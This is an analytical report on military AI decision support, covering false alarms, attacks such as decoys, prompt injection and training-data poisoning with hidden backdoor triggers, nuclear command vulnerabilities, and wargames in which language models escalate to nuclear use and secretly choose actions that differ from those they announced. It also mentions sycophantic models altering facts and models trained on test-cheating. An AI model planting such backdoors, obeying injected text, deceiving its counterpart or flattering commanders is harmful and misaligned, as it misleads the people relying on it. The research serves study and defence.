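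The time available also predicts the outcome poorly. NORAD's officers made the right call with perhaps ten minutes to decide, while the planners of the Minab strike made their error despite having months. People seem to check when their organisation expects them to, and a long deadline doesn't help much if everyone assumes that someone else has already checked. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators were examining the work of Central Command, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the agency that analyses satellite images. Each had some reason to think that another had verified the building.

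### What an enemy could copy

Enemy deception caused none of these errors. Iranian gunboats put pressure on the crew of the Vincennes, but there is no evidence that Iran meant to make the ship fire on an airliner. But an enemy could create similar conditions on purpose.

The 1979 alarm showed that realistic but false data could reach the main American command centres simultaneously. Checks with radar stations exposed the error, so an intruder who inserted such data would also want to silence the stations or cut the telephone lines to them. In 1980, officers had a clue that the alarm was false because command posts showed different numbers of missiles. An intruder could remove that clue by making every post show the same number.

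On the Vincennes, a single wrong label affected how the crew interpreted everything that followed. An enemy who wanted a ship's crew to mistake an airliner for a fighter could transmit a military identification code from near the runway, ideally while the ship was already under attack. This would be a form of reflexive control. Trying it with one's own airliner would be reckless, but a state could also use another country's.

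An enemy can isolate even a fully equipped Patriot crew by jamming its links to headquarters. The crew would then have to choose between trusting its own screen and holding fire while a missile might be coming.

Minab suggests the method of attack that would be hardest to notice. If a wrong record can survive for a decade by accident, one that an intruder has changed might survive as well. The intruder would only need to alter the description of one building and wait for a war, without having to defeat any AI. An enemy who knew the records were old could also gain without touching them, by moving its troops out of listed buildings and letting the attacker waste missiles. Commanders who bypass routine warnings about stale data would also bypass the warning about a tampered record.

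### Would more speed have helped?

In the Tornado case, firing faster could only have made things worse. The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. The crew had no way to know that, and if the jet had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed them. A faster connection to headquarters might have helped, because headquarters could have told them within that minute that a friendly aircraft was in the area.

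Rogers had considered firing when the airliner was about 20 nautical miles away but held off until it was about ten. At roughly 380 knots, it would then have reached the ship in about a minute and a half. A faster weapon would not have changed his decision, but a computer could have worked out in less than a second that the aircraft was climbing. If the main screen had shown this as a simple arrow, the false report that the aircraft was diving would have been much harder to believe.

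Quick checking did help at NORAD, because nobody had to use the time it saved to launch. If officers had needed 20 minutes to contact the radar stations, they might have had to advise the president about missiles that seemed only minutes from landing. But an automatic response in under six minutes would have acted on the test data before anyone discovered what it was.

The building in Minab could not move, so striking it a day or a month later would have made little difference to the campaign, even if it had still been part of the base. The only delay that mattered was in passing on the analyst's note, which never reached the target database in at least six years.

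## Can an enemy attack the AI that advises a commander?

An enemy can mislead an AI decision support system without breaking into a computer. If soldiers put an inflatable missile launcher in a field, a drone's camera records it accurately, but the image-recognition model labels it a real launcher and the software recommends a strike on the decoy. Other attacks target the model's training data, the text it is given, or the computers it runs on.

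### What an attacker can reach, and whether anyone would notice

Decoys and camouflage can mislead the AI by changing what its sensors detect. Armies used them against human observers long before AI, but a model may rely on details that people ignore. A small change in a truck's paint or heat can change how the model labels it while a person still recognizes it, so an officer who looks at the picture may catch the error. If a decoy imitates a launcher's heat and radar reflection as well as its appearance, the staff may learn that it is fake only when a missile hits it and no fire follows.

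An attacker who can reach the training data can cause mistakes without fooling the sensors. Image-recognition models learn from thousands of labelled pictures, and an attacker can add pictures or false labels that train a model to make a particular mistake, which is called data poisoning. An attacker would most like to create a backdoor, a fault that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a certain mark on a vehicle's roof. Tests without the trigger wouldn't reveal the fault, so the victim would probably notice nothing until the trigger appeared, and might then take the mistake for an ordinary one.

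Language models also can't always distinguish an officer's instructions from sentences in a document that look like instructions, because they receive both as one body of text. An attacker who expects the officer's software to read a web page can put such sentences there, a method known as prompt injection, or fill the page with false reports. The officer sees a fluent summary and would have to open the original to notice anything wrong.

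An enemy can make the software completely unavailable by bombing a data centre, cutting an undersea cable or jamming a satellite link. The staff soon notices, because the map freezes or the answers stop. A partial loss is easier to miss. If three of ten sensor feeds drop out and the software keeps drawing its map from the other seven, the map may still look complete.

### Counter-AI warfare

Chinese officers have begun to combine these methods. On 20 May 2025 PLA Daily, the Chinese military's official newspaper, published an article by Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie on "counter-AI" operations. *PLA Watch #5* (Morris, Gao and Wei, 2025) places the article in a series about data in modern war. The concept resembles system destruction warfare applied to software. It divides an enemy's AI into data, algorithms and computing power, and the newspaper argued that the most reliable approach is to attack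 all three at once, according to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*.

Attacks on data include junk reports, corrupted training examples, and coatings or transmitters that disguise one vehicle as another, even imitating the vibration of its engine. Attacks on algorithms use inputs that exploit a model's weak spots, or manoeuvres that don't fit the patterns it has learned. The PLA would attack computing power by striking data centres and links, or by flooding the airwaves with noise so that the enemy's computers waste capacity processing it.

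The three kinds of attack can reinforce each other. A staff that suspects a decoy could compare the drone's picture with a radar image, but this takes time and computing power, and both run short when the system is also sorting through thousands of false signals.

The PLA has practised at least part of this. In a night exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert, the Red side's commander set out decoy guns and false signals that imitated real units. The Blue side's sensors and AI-assisted targeting mistook the decoys for real artillery. Blue seemed to have destroyed Red's guns, but by firing it had revealed the positions of its own. Red destroyed more than half of Blue's fire units before the controllers stopped the exercise. Defense One's explanation comes from the winning commander. Nobody ran the same exercise against a Blue side without AI, and human gunners might have fired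 at the decoys too.

An article in PLA Daily is also weaker evidence than an order or a manual. The translator of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, another PLA Daily article, explains that editors review the newspaper's contents for agreement with military and party positions. An idea published there is acceptable to the leadership, but the forces may not have adopted it.

Officers in Taiwan and the United States have proposed similar attacks. In Taiwan's navy journal, 張's *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming* urges the navy to use polluted data and tactical deception against Chinese AI. Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that the United States should secretly poison the training data of its rivals' military AI, starting in peacetime.

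### What China wants for its own commanders

China is building the kind of system it plans to attack. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), by researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024.

Some of the PLA's requests concern targeting, such as software to combine satellite and drone images or to pick out submarines from sonar. Others are for much higher levels of command, such as systems that would collect news, social media and business data from around the world, predict political tension and unrest, and help commanders plan a response to "major international and domestic events". Probasco and colleagues think the PLA values decision support partly because it doesn't trust its own officers' judgement, the concern behind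 Xi's complaint about the "five incapables".

An enemy can easily feed misleading text to a system that reads the open internet, since anyone can publish there. The system could also make mistakes without being attacked. If Washington sends an aircraft carrier towards Taiwan and says publicly that the visit is routine, Chinese software might give more weight to thousands of excited posts about war than to the official statement. Probasco and colleagues conclude that the United States may have to rethink how it sends signals to Beijing in a crisis.

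The PLA also asked for tools to make and detect false material. One request described a library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages that operators could use to build deepfakes. Another specified four different models for detecting deepfakes.

These records show what the PLA wanted to try. Most of the contracts were small, and many allowed only three to six months for the work, which suggests they were for prototypes. The researchers saw no classified documents and can't tell which systems worked or whether any unit uses them.

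Chinese writers have warned about these weaknesses for years. One wrote in PLA Daily (2020) that algorithms built on big data were still vulnerable to poisoned data. More recent articles in the newspaper call for officers to practise spotting and overruling bad advice. According to Morris and colleagues, some officers rely too much on automated systems, while many others still prefer intuition to data.

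### Poisoned data in the laboratory

Most of the recent evidence on poisoning comes from small language models. Researchers measure a model's size in parameters, the numbers set during training. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text, much of it from the public web, and then train it further to make it useful and safe.

An attacker may need to add very little poisoned text to a model's training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included a fixed number of false documents. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, every model produced gibberish when given the trigger phrase, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of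 the largest model's training text.

A staff would notice gibberish at once, so this backdoor would work as an availability attack. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous backdoor, in which a trigger makes the model run an attacker's command. They built models that carry out tasks on a computer, poisoning 0.1 percent of the initial training text and keeping all the later training clean. The trigger could be ordinary text that the victim's own files might contain.

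The researchers gave each model 32 attempts at every test request and counted a success if at least one attempt produced the command. The success rate was 13 percent for the model with 600 million parameters, 52 percent for 1.7 billion and 93 percent for 4 billion. Because one success in 32 attempts was enough, the average chance on a single attempt could be as low as 8 percent in the largest model, which is still a serious risk for software that a headquarters uses thousands of times a day. On ordinary requests, the poisoned models almost never produced the command. The largest scored 58.5 percent on general tests of ability, against 58.3 percent for a clean model, so those tests would not have warned a buyer.

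Later training sometimes removes a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), which covers models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, reports that a backdoor planted during further training stopped working after the model was trained on clean examples of preferred answers. Hu and colleagues used the same kind of clean training, but it had almost no effect on the backdoor in their largest model. They had planted it much earlier, in the initial training text, which may explain the different result. Souly and colleagues found that training on more clean text gradually weakened one of their backdoors, but they did not test whether any would survive safety training.

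Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed in November, in *Homeopathic Learning*, that clean training data can even make poisoned data more effective. They told Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on these lists, with or without harmless lists that the original model had written for other users, and asked it ordinary questions.

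| Training data | German answers when the question mentions Michael |
|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned lists | 0% |
| 20 times as many poisoned lists | At most 4% |
| 5,000 poisoned lists and 100,000 harmless ones | 72% |
| Mixtures of the two, with all the names removed | 0% |

The model trained on the mixture never answered in German when the question didn't mention Michael. A smaller model, Gemma-3-4b, answered in German 99 percent of the time when the question mentioned him.

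Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, so training cannot separate them and links the German habit to the task. The harmless lists contain the same task without the name or the habit. When these are added to the training data, only the name distinguishes the lists with the habit from those without it, so training links the habit to the name.

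The effect also appeared with a more worrying habit. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B only on examples of a model cheating to pass a test, each with an instruction to cheat. Under the same instruction, it then gave harmful or hostile answers to 7 percent of unrelated questions, up from 4 percent before training. When four-fifths of the training examples were clean, the rate rose to 16 percent. Under a normal instruction, it stayed at about 4 percent.

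An armed force's inspectors might train a test model on a contractor's batch of training data alone and find nothing wrong. The batch could still create a backdoor once engineers merge it with clean data from elsewhere, but only if the clean data resembles the poisoned data. When the researchers replaced all the harmless number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared.

None of these experiments involved a military system. The closest is *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025), in which poisoning made a language model misclassify computer security alerts. That task resembles a staff officer's, since the model sorts warnings for a person who can't read them all. Armed forces also buy much larger models than those in the experiments. The results of Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more vulnerable to poisoning, but the team tested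 only three sizes.

### What has happened in wars

Armies have attacked the sensors and communications links that AI depends on. Russia and Ukraine, for example, do this with decoys and jamming, but these methods work whether or not the victim uses AI.

There is no publicly confirmed case of an armed force poisoning the training data of an enemy's decision support system in a war. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a successful attacker would keep quiet and the victim might not know. But such an attack would be hard. The pictures used to train a military recognition model come largely from a force's own drones and satellites, so an enemy would need a spy or a breach to change them. Commercial language models are more exposed because they learn from the web. Conti considers the United States particularly vulnerable because its forces and contractors use open-source, commercial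 and foreign data.

Specialists seem to expect simpler methods than poisoning training data. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) lists the four attacks on military AI that experts considered most likely: blinding sensors, spreading misinformation to confuse algorithms, cutting undersea cables and spying in suppliers' laboratories. These were opinions from interviews and a workshop, but they make sense, since jamming a sensor gives quick results.

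### To check or not to check

A commander who knows about these attacks faces a difficult choice between saving time and checking the AI's advice. Suppose an AI-DSS proposes 20 targets and saves 20 minutes of analysis on each, or 400 minutes in all. If a thorough check also takes 20 minutes, checking every target uses up the whole saving, but with no checks the staff could act on targets that result from an enemy's deception.

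The staff could check five targets at random and save 300 of the 400 minutes. If the software has malfunctioned and got four of the 20 targets wrong, the five checks have a 72 percent chance of finding at least one error. If an enemy has planted a single false target, the chance is only 25 percent. Random checks are therefore much better at detecting a malfunction than an enemy's deception, because an enemy may need only one error in the right place.

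Giving up the software can also lead to more errors. The program described earlier classified 90 of 100 vehicles correctly, while an officer managed 70. If there is a 20 percent chance that somebody has tampered with the program, and a tampered version would get only 50 right, it will still get 82 right on average. The officer should therefore keep using it unless the chance of tampering is above 50 percent. If a tampered version would get only 10 right, the average would be 74, and the officer should give it up only if the chance were above 25 percent.

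This calculation counts all mistakes equally, but an enemy would choose the most harmful ones. If the tampered program would label a school bus as a launcher, a much weaker suspicion of tampering would justify switching it off for that kind of target, though switching it off entirely would still be a mistake.

Conti argues that an enemy who loses trust in its AI could hesitate and go back to slower human work. An attacker might get the same result with a convincing rumour that the AI has been compromised. Trust may then be slow to return. Staff can correct a false database record once they find it, but a poisoned model may need retraining, and somebody first has to decide which data is safe to use.

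*AI and International Security* (2023), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that too much or too little trust in AI may lead to escalation between states. A government may attack because it believes a false warning, or be caught unprepared because it ignores a true one.

### Is any of this new?

Kunertova argues that military AI creates no new kind of vulnerability. Hackers, spies and jammers threatened command systems before AI, and good security and reliable power supplies still protect against them. But attacks do more harm once commanders depend on the software, because speed and complexity leave more room for human error. Her experts rated people as the most vulnerable part of the system, ahead of data and algorithms, with computing power last. People fall for forged emails, misread what they see and lose skills they no longer practise.

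The school in Minab supports her view, since the fatal error was an old record that people had failed to correct. A PLA Daily article on AI flattery also supports it. Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* describes the article's warning that models may alter facts to suit their users' biases. A general who already expects an attack could then receive an analysis that supports that expectation, without any enemy interference.

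Others think AI fails in new ways. Rajan and Badman (2025) argue that weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions bring new risks, including poor reliability in unfamiliar surroundings and unexpected escalation. *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage*, a 2023 CSET study by Wyatt Hoffman and Heeu Millie Kim, argues that nobody can guarantee an AI decision-support system will behave as intended, because it works from patterns in data, and that fixing one weakness often makes another worse.

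The two sides are partly answering different questions, one about how an attacker gets in and the other about how to find the damage afterwards. Kunertova is right that an attacker gets in by familiar routes, such as a bribed contractor or a stolen password. If an intruder changes an ordinary program, engineers can compare it with a clean copy, but in a poisoned model the damage lies somewhere among billions of numbers that nobody can read, and there may never have been a clean copy. Ordinary testing may reveal little, since the test scores in the experiment by Hu and colleagues were nearly identical. Kunertova also accepts that complexity makes foreign interference hard to tell from a malfunction.

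### Interfering with a rival's AI in a crisis

That confusion could be most dangerous before a war begins. Hoffman and Kim describe three ways problems with AI could turn a crisis into an unplanned conflict.

The first is an accident. Suppose one state interferes with its rival's air-defence software to hide a few reconnaissance aircraft, but the software fails in an unforeseen way and reports a large attack, so the rival fires.

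In the second case, leaders act deliberately on bad information. Their software may be insecure, poorly trained or unsuited to the question, and may misclassify a military exercise as preparation for an invasion. They mobilise in what they consider self-defence, and the other side sees the mobilisation as a threat.

The third begins when a government discovers that somebody has tampered with its AI. The software might help protect its mobile missile launchers, and the government might not be able to tell whether the intruders were only watching or can disable the system at will. A government that already expects a war may decide to use the missiles while it still can. Lindsay described this pressure in nuclear crises, and here even an intrusion meant only for spying could produce it.

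The CSET study describes a dilemma. Leaders want AI to reduce their uncertainty about the enemy, but relying on it makes them uncertain about the AI. Hoffman and Kim recommend leaving questions such as an adversary's intentions to human judgement. They also want the United States to commit to restraint in attacking AI systems where the risk of escalation is significant, and to encourage China to take similar precautions.

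Their argument rests on scenarios that no known crisis has followed. Kunertova's workshop gives some reason to doubt it. Its participants discussed an AI-enabled drone attack on the Baltic region and concluded that the choice of target, the damage and the casualties would drive escalation, whether or not the weapons used AI. But they were judging a visible attack, whereas a government that has found an intruder in its warning software has no damage to measure and has to guess what the intruder wanted.

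The danger of an attack depends on what the AI does. An attack that causes errors in the software directing an artillery battery carries little extra risk in a war that has already started, but errors in the software used to tell a president whether missiles are coming could be disastrous. An attacker may not know whether the two systems share data.

Poisoning is also difficult because it has to happen long before the crisis. Conti wants planners to design triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations, but they would have to do so without testing the rival's finished system. Experiments by Clarke and colleagues show that the effect of poison can also depend on the data it is mixed with, which the attacker doesn't control. Conti lists "misfires" among the benefits of eroding a rival's confidence. But in a crisis between nuclear powers, the state that planted the poison would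 have good reason to fear a misfire. It could prevent one only by telling its rival which system not to trust, and the rival might not believe it.

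## Do cyber threats and deadlines push leaders and AI models to escalate?

Nuclear-armed states depend on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of an attack and carry orders to missiles, bombers and submarines. A president who learns during a crisis that the enemy may be able to shut these systems down would feel the pressure Lindsay described to fire first, while the order can still get through.

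*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) quotes a 1987 warning by Ashton Carter, later US defense secretary, that the superpowers could become so afraid of their command systems' vulnerability that they would seriously consider striking first. Much of the later writing about cyberattacks and nuclear weapons makes the same prediction.

Lindsay also pointed out that leaders who doubt their command systems might back down. A third possibility is that a government becomes so sure it can disable its rival's weapons that it attacks. No real crisis has shown which prediction is right, so Schneider and colleagues tested all three in a wargame.

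### Four versions of the same crisis

The game had 580 players in 115 teams, at places including the US Naval War College, Stanford, Norway, Argentina and Thailand. About 71 percent of the players were American, and more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience. Roughly one in six was a nuclear expert, and about as many were cyber experts.

Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of "Our State". Its rival, "Other State", was equally strong, and both had nuclear weapons on land, at sea and in the air. In the first crisis, Other State stirred up an uprising in a region of Our State, claimed the region and threatened to defend it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, Other State invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first. After each briefing, the team wrote a plan and chose from a list of 16 actions. The two crises took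 about three hours to play.

The organisers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions, using two handouts. The team learned from one handout whether it had an exploit, meaning a way to hack Other State's NC3 and cut off its ability to launch. It learned from the other whether Other State could do the same to Our State. The wording for the two exploits was nearly identical. The attack was likely to succeed, but nobody knew how long its effects would last.

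| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first crisis | Used the exploit, first crisis | Used the exploit, second crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | About half as often | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | – | – | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | – | – | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. In the second, 81 percent of teams put their nuclear forces on alert, including almost 90 percent of those with an exploit. The teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to do so. Nine percent of teams used nuclear weapons, and all of them had an exploit.

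That 9 percent is only about ten teams. If half the teams had the exploit and it made no difference, the chance that all ten would come from that half is roughly one in 1,000, so the link with the exploit is probably real. But the gap between 21 and 11 percent is about three teams, which could easily be luck.

### Why vulnerable teams held back

Teams with a vulnerability did not rush to fire their nuclear weapons before they lost the ability to. Among players whose team had a vulnerability but no exploit, 60 percent said after the first crisis that the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons, and 48 percent said so after the second. One player wrote that the team doubted whether its nuclear deterrent "was real". No team wrote in its plan that it was using nuclear weapons because it feared a cyberattack.

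Their caution makes sense if they doubted that an order to fire would get through. A nuclear threat is less convincing when the other side knows it may be able to block the launch, and starting a nuclear war is even more dangerous if half the missiles might fail to launch.

Schneider and colleagues deliberately described a more powerful cyberattack than a real state could probably carry out. This strengthens the finding about restraint, because a weaker threat would presumably put less pressure on a team to fire first. But the players only read that they were vulnerable. They did not experience an attack, and no opposing team reacted to their moves. The game is therefore better evidence about leaders who know of a weakness than about leaders who have ten minutes to work out why they have lost contact with their submarines.

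### Why teams with an exploit attacked

The players treated the two handouts very differently, although the wording was almost the same. Many vulnerable teams planned to patch the flaw, even though the handout said it was unclear how. Teams with an exploit mostly assumed it would work. In the second crisis, just over 30 percent of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway.

Their most common reason for using the exploit was to limit Other State's ability to launch a nuclear attack. Many also considered hacking less escalatory than bombing because it was covert and the enemy might not know who had done it.

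Teams often treated the exploit as the first step in a larger plan. In the second crisis, 43 teams wrote about a counterforce campaign, meaning an attack on the enemy's nuclear forces. Of these, 20 relied on hacking NC3, 19 combined the hack with other attacks such as air strikes, and four left it out. One team planned to hack Other State's NC3, destroy its nuclear weapons with conventional strikes, retake the lost territory and force a surrender. Another planned to hack the NC3, admit to the hack and give Other State three hours to withdraw or face a nuclear attack.

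Lindsay and another political scientist, Erik Gartzke, have described why such a plan is tempting. A government may lose its cyber access at any moment, so it is under pressure to strike with aircraft or missiles while it still has that access. This is the same time pressure as in the original fear, but the attacker feels it first.

The game can't show what Other State would have done next. Its leaders would have found their NC3 failing while bombers approached their missile bases, which is about the strongest reason they could have to fire first. If any of their weapons still worked, the attacker's confidence could have led to the nuclear strike that the hack was supposed to prevent.

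A team's own vulnerability discouraged hacking only while the stakes were fairly low. In the first crisis, teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability used the exploit about half as often as teams with an exploit alone. In the second, they used it slightly more often. Some teams said they had to assume their own NC3 was compromised and wanted to gain time by disabling the enemy's. Mutual vulnerability may therefore do little to deter cyberattacks on NC3 once an invasion has begun.

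### Letting others fire

One dangerous effect of vulnerability was that many teams turned to predelegation or automatic launch to make sure they could still retaliate. One team wanted to advertise "dead hand" orders, under which its forces would retaliate even if its leaders were dead or out of contact. In the first, milder crisis, another team gave lower-level commanders authority to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3, and planned to tell Other State it had done so.

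Predelegation lets commanders fire without orders from the capital, so an enemy gains less by cutting off the capital, and the president has less reason to fire early. However, each commander then has to judge whether an attack has taken place. Under the second team's orders, a commander whose line went dead would need to tell a cyberattack from an ordinary fault, like the failed chip behind one of the NORAD false alarms. Suppose ten commanders have this authority, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of mistaking a fault for an attack during a crisis. There is then almost a 10 percent chance that at least one of them will fire because of a fault.

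This finding is based on what teams wrote in their plans, where they could easily choose a "dead hand." A real government would need months or years to build such an automatic launch system, and its generals might object. Predelegation is more plausible in a crisis because a president can order it.

### Hubs, shared networks and bad data

Schneider (2026) argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that the danger also depends on how a state has built its networks. A network consists of nodes, such as sensors and command posts, and the links between them. The internet has so many small nodes and alternative routes that it keeps working after losing many of them. A network with a few big hubs is easier to control and more efficient, but losing one or two hubs may bring it down.

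Schneider connects these designs with three routes to nuclear use:

- Deliberate use is a choice that serves a strategy. A network with a few hubs makes it more likely, because an attacker can be confident that disabling those hubs will blind or silence the other side. That confidence grows if the hubs serve only nuclear forces, since the attacker then knows what it is hitting.
- Inadvertent use grows out of a conventional war that neither side meant to take further. It is most likely when a few big hubs serve both nuclear and conventional forces, a condition called entanglement. One side may attack a data centre to stop conventional missiles, while the other sees its nuclear warning system fail and expects a nuclear strike.
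- Accidental use happens without any decision to start a nuclear war, for example through a misunderstood order. Schneider expects it most in networks with many small, entangled nodes, which are so complex that faults and attacks can have effects nobody foresaw.

A network with many nodes that serve only nuclear forces would be the safest, but the most expensive and least efficient. It would also be harder to control. States keep the number of nuclear command posts small so that a rogue officer cannot launch a missile.

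American missile warning shows how modernisation can reduce one risk and increase another. During the Cold War, the warning system depended on a few satellites, and both sides knew that attacking them would look like the start of a nuclear war. Today the system uses many more sensors, so losing one matters less. But these sensors also track ships and conventional forces, and their data flow into a small number of processing centres.

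An attacker could try to shut down one of these centres, for instance by cutting its power or data links. Schneider considers this difficult, and most centres should have backups. Changing the data may be easier and may do more harm. The centres combine reports from many sensors using complicated algorithms that few operators understand. Operators who find one false report may not know which others to doubt, and may stop trusting the whole system.

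In the Texas National Security Review interview *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability*, Schneider illustrates this with a first job as a young officer in South Korea, watching a screen for signs of a North Korean attack. When an alarming track appeared, a more experienced colleague explained that only a few sensors worked at that hour and they tended to malfunction in a particular way. Schneider could therefore doubt that track and still believe the rest of the screen. With today's many sensors, Schneider would expect to believe either everything on the screen or nothing.

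Schneider ranks attacks on trust in data as the most dangerous because they are more likely to succeed than attacks on command posts and could reach people already under great strain. If fear of cyberattack has led a government to put its forces on alert and predelegate authority to fire, even slightly corrupted data might cause an accident.

### How this fits the wargame

Schneider now regards attacks that create doubt as the most dangerous kind. This ranking seems to contradict the 2023 result, because players in the game who doubted their systems became more careful.

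Part of the explanation is that the game and the article are about different people. The players acted as cabinets deciding whether to start a nuclear war. The article is mainly concerned with an officer at a missile base or on an aircraft, to whom a worried cabinet may have delegated authority. The game offers some evidence that worried cabinets would delegate it, because vulnerable teams chose predelegation. It did not test what happens when an officer with that authority receives false data.

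In the interview, Schneider says that manipulated data and AI could also produce "misplaced certainty" rather than doubt. An officer who doesn't notice that data has been forged in an integrity attack will be as confident as the teams that trusted their exploit. The game's vulnerable teams knew about their weakness from the start, so their restraint is weak evidence of how leaders would act if they had been fooled.

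Some of the disagreement remains. Schneider also says that deliberate escalation is empirically the most likely path to war, and that there are very few examples of wars starting by accident. The article acknowledges that people have been cautious about nuclear false alarms so far. It also calls command posts the most dangerous vulnerabilities but later ranks attacks on data first, apparently because the final ranking gives more weight to likelihood. The ranking is a reasonable argument about what attackers could do, but the evidence that overconfidence is dangerous is stronger because it comes from a randomised comparison.

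### Language models as leaders

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but North Korea and Israel, have said in some form that humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. An AI decision support system could still influence a leader through the options it presents and how it describes them, so researchers have begun to test what language models recommend.

In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared AI models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when details of the scenario changed. Those models are now several generations old, and the simulation had no nuclear options.

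Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put three later models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in charge of nuclear-armed states. The models played 21 games against one another and against copies of themselves, totaling 329 turns. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since.

On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one they had announced. They had 30 options, from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. The models saw descriptions of the options without numbers. The side that chose the more escalatory option generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level option, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that an "accident"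 would move the action one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew that the extra escalation was accidental.

The models escalated far more readily than the human teams. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of games. That figure seems to include every choice above a certain step on the escalation ladder. Two of the higher steps are only threats to attack cities, so the share of games with an actual nuclear strike may be lower. No model chose any of the eight concessions available, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear moves.

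### What deadlines changed

Nine of the games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, the side with more territory won. Eleven of these 12 games ended in an outright win, and six ended well before the deadline. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with deadlines than in games without them.

| | Without a deadline | With a deadline |
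|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2's record against other models | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses |
| Claude's record | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses |
| Gemini's record | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses |
| Typical highest step GPT-5.2 reached | Moving tactical nuclear weapons forward | Threatening to attack cities |
| Full-scale nuclear wars | 0 | 3 |

GPT-5.2 usually held back in games without a deadline, and its opponents learned they could take territory from it. When there was a deadline, it often waited until the final turns and then escalated sharply. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

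Gemini deliberately chose one of the three full-scale nuclear wars, on the fourth turn of a game in which both sides expected a first strike. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lower step and the simulated accident raised it to full-scale nuclear war, although some of Payne's footnotes describe these as choices too. In one of them, GPT-5.2 had ordered several tactical nuclear strikes that it called "strictly limited to military targets". This illustrates the risk of planning a limited nuclear war, which an accident can escalate beyond what the planner chose.

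GPT-5.2's record is unlikely to be luck. If its six wins had been spread at random across its 12 games against other models, the chance that all six came in games with a deadline would be only 3 percent.

It is much less certain that the deadline itself caused the change, because the games with deadlines also used different stories. In one, the model was told that the side that struck first would probably survive and that failing to act meant "certain destruction". In another, defeat meant the end of the nation's independence, and the model was told to consider all options. Either story might have led to a nuclear strike without a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the games can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story, but thinks the models' behaviour was consistent enough across scenarios to make timing the likelier cause. Running the same story with and without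 a deadline would be a much better test.

These deadlines also differ from the time pressure on a human commander. They limited the number of turns but didn't reduce the time the models had to think on each one. Nothing after the last turn affected the result, so a player that was behind on that turn would lose by waiting, and a nuclear attack that gained enough territory counted as a win. A real president would still have to live with the consequences. The closest real equivalent is a leader who believes that the last chance to act is about to pass and that defeat would be final.

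### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, first released in August 2026) tested models as advisers rather than commanders. Experts in international relations wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 questions. They put each question to each of eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

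The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. Several of these have successors.

In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. In one example, Chinese conventional strikes have destroyed half of the American nuclear arsenal, and Gemini advises Washington to threaten a nuclear response. The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, and almost all of these were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude never did.

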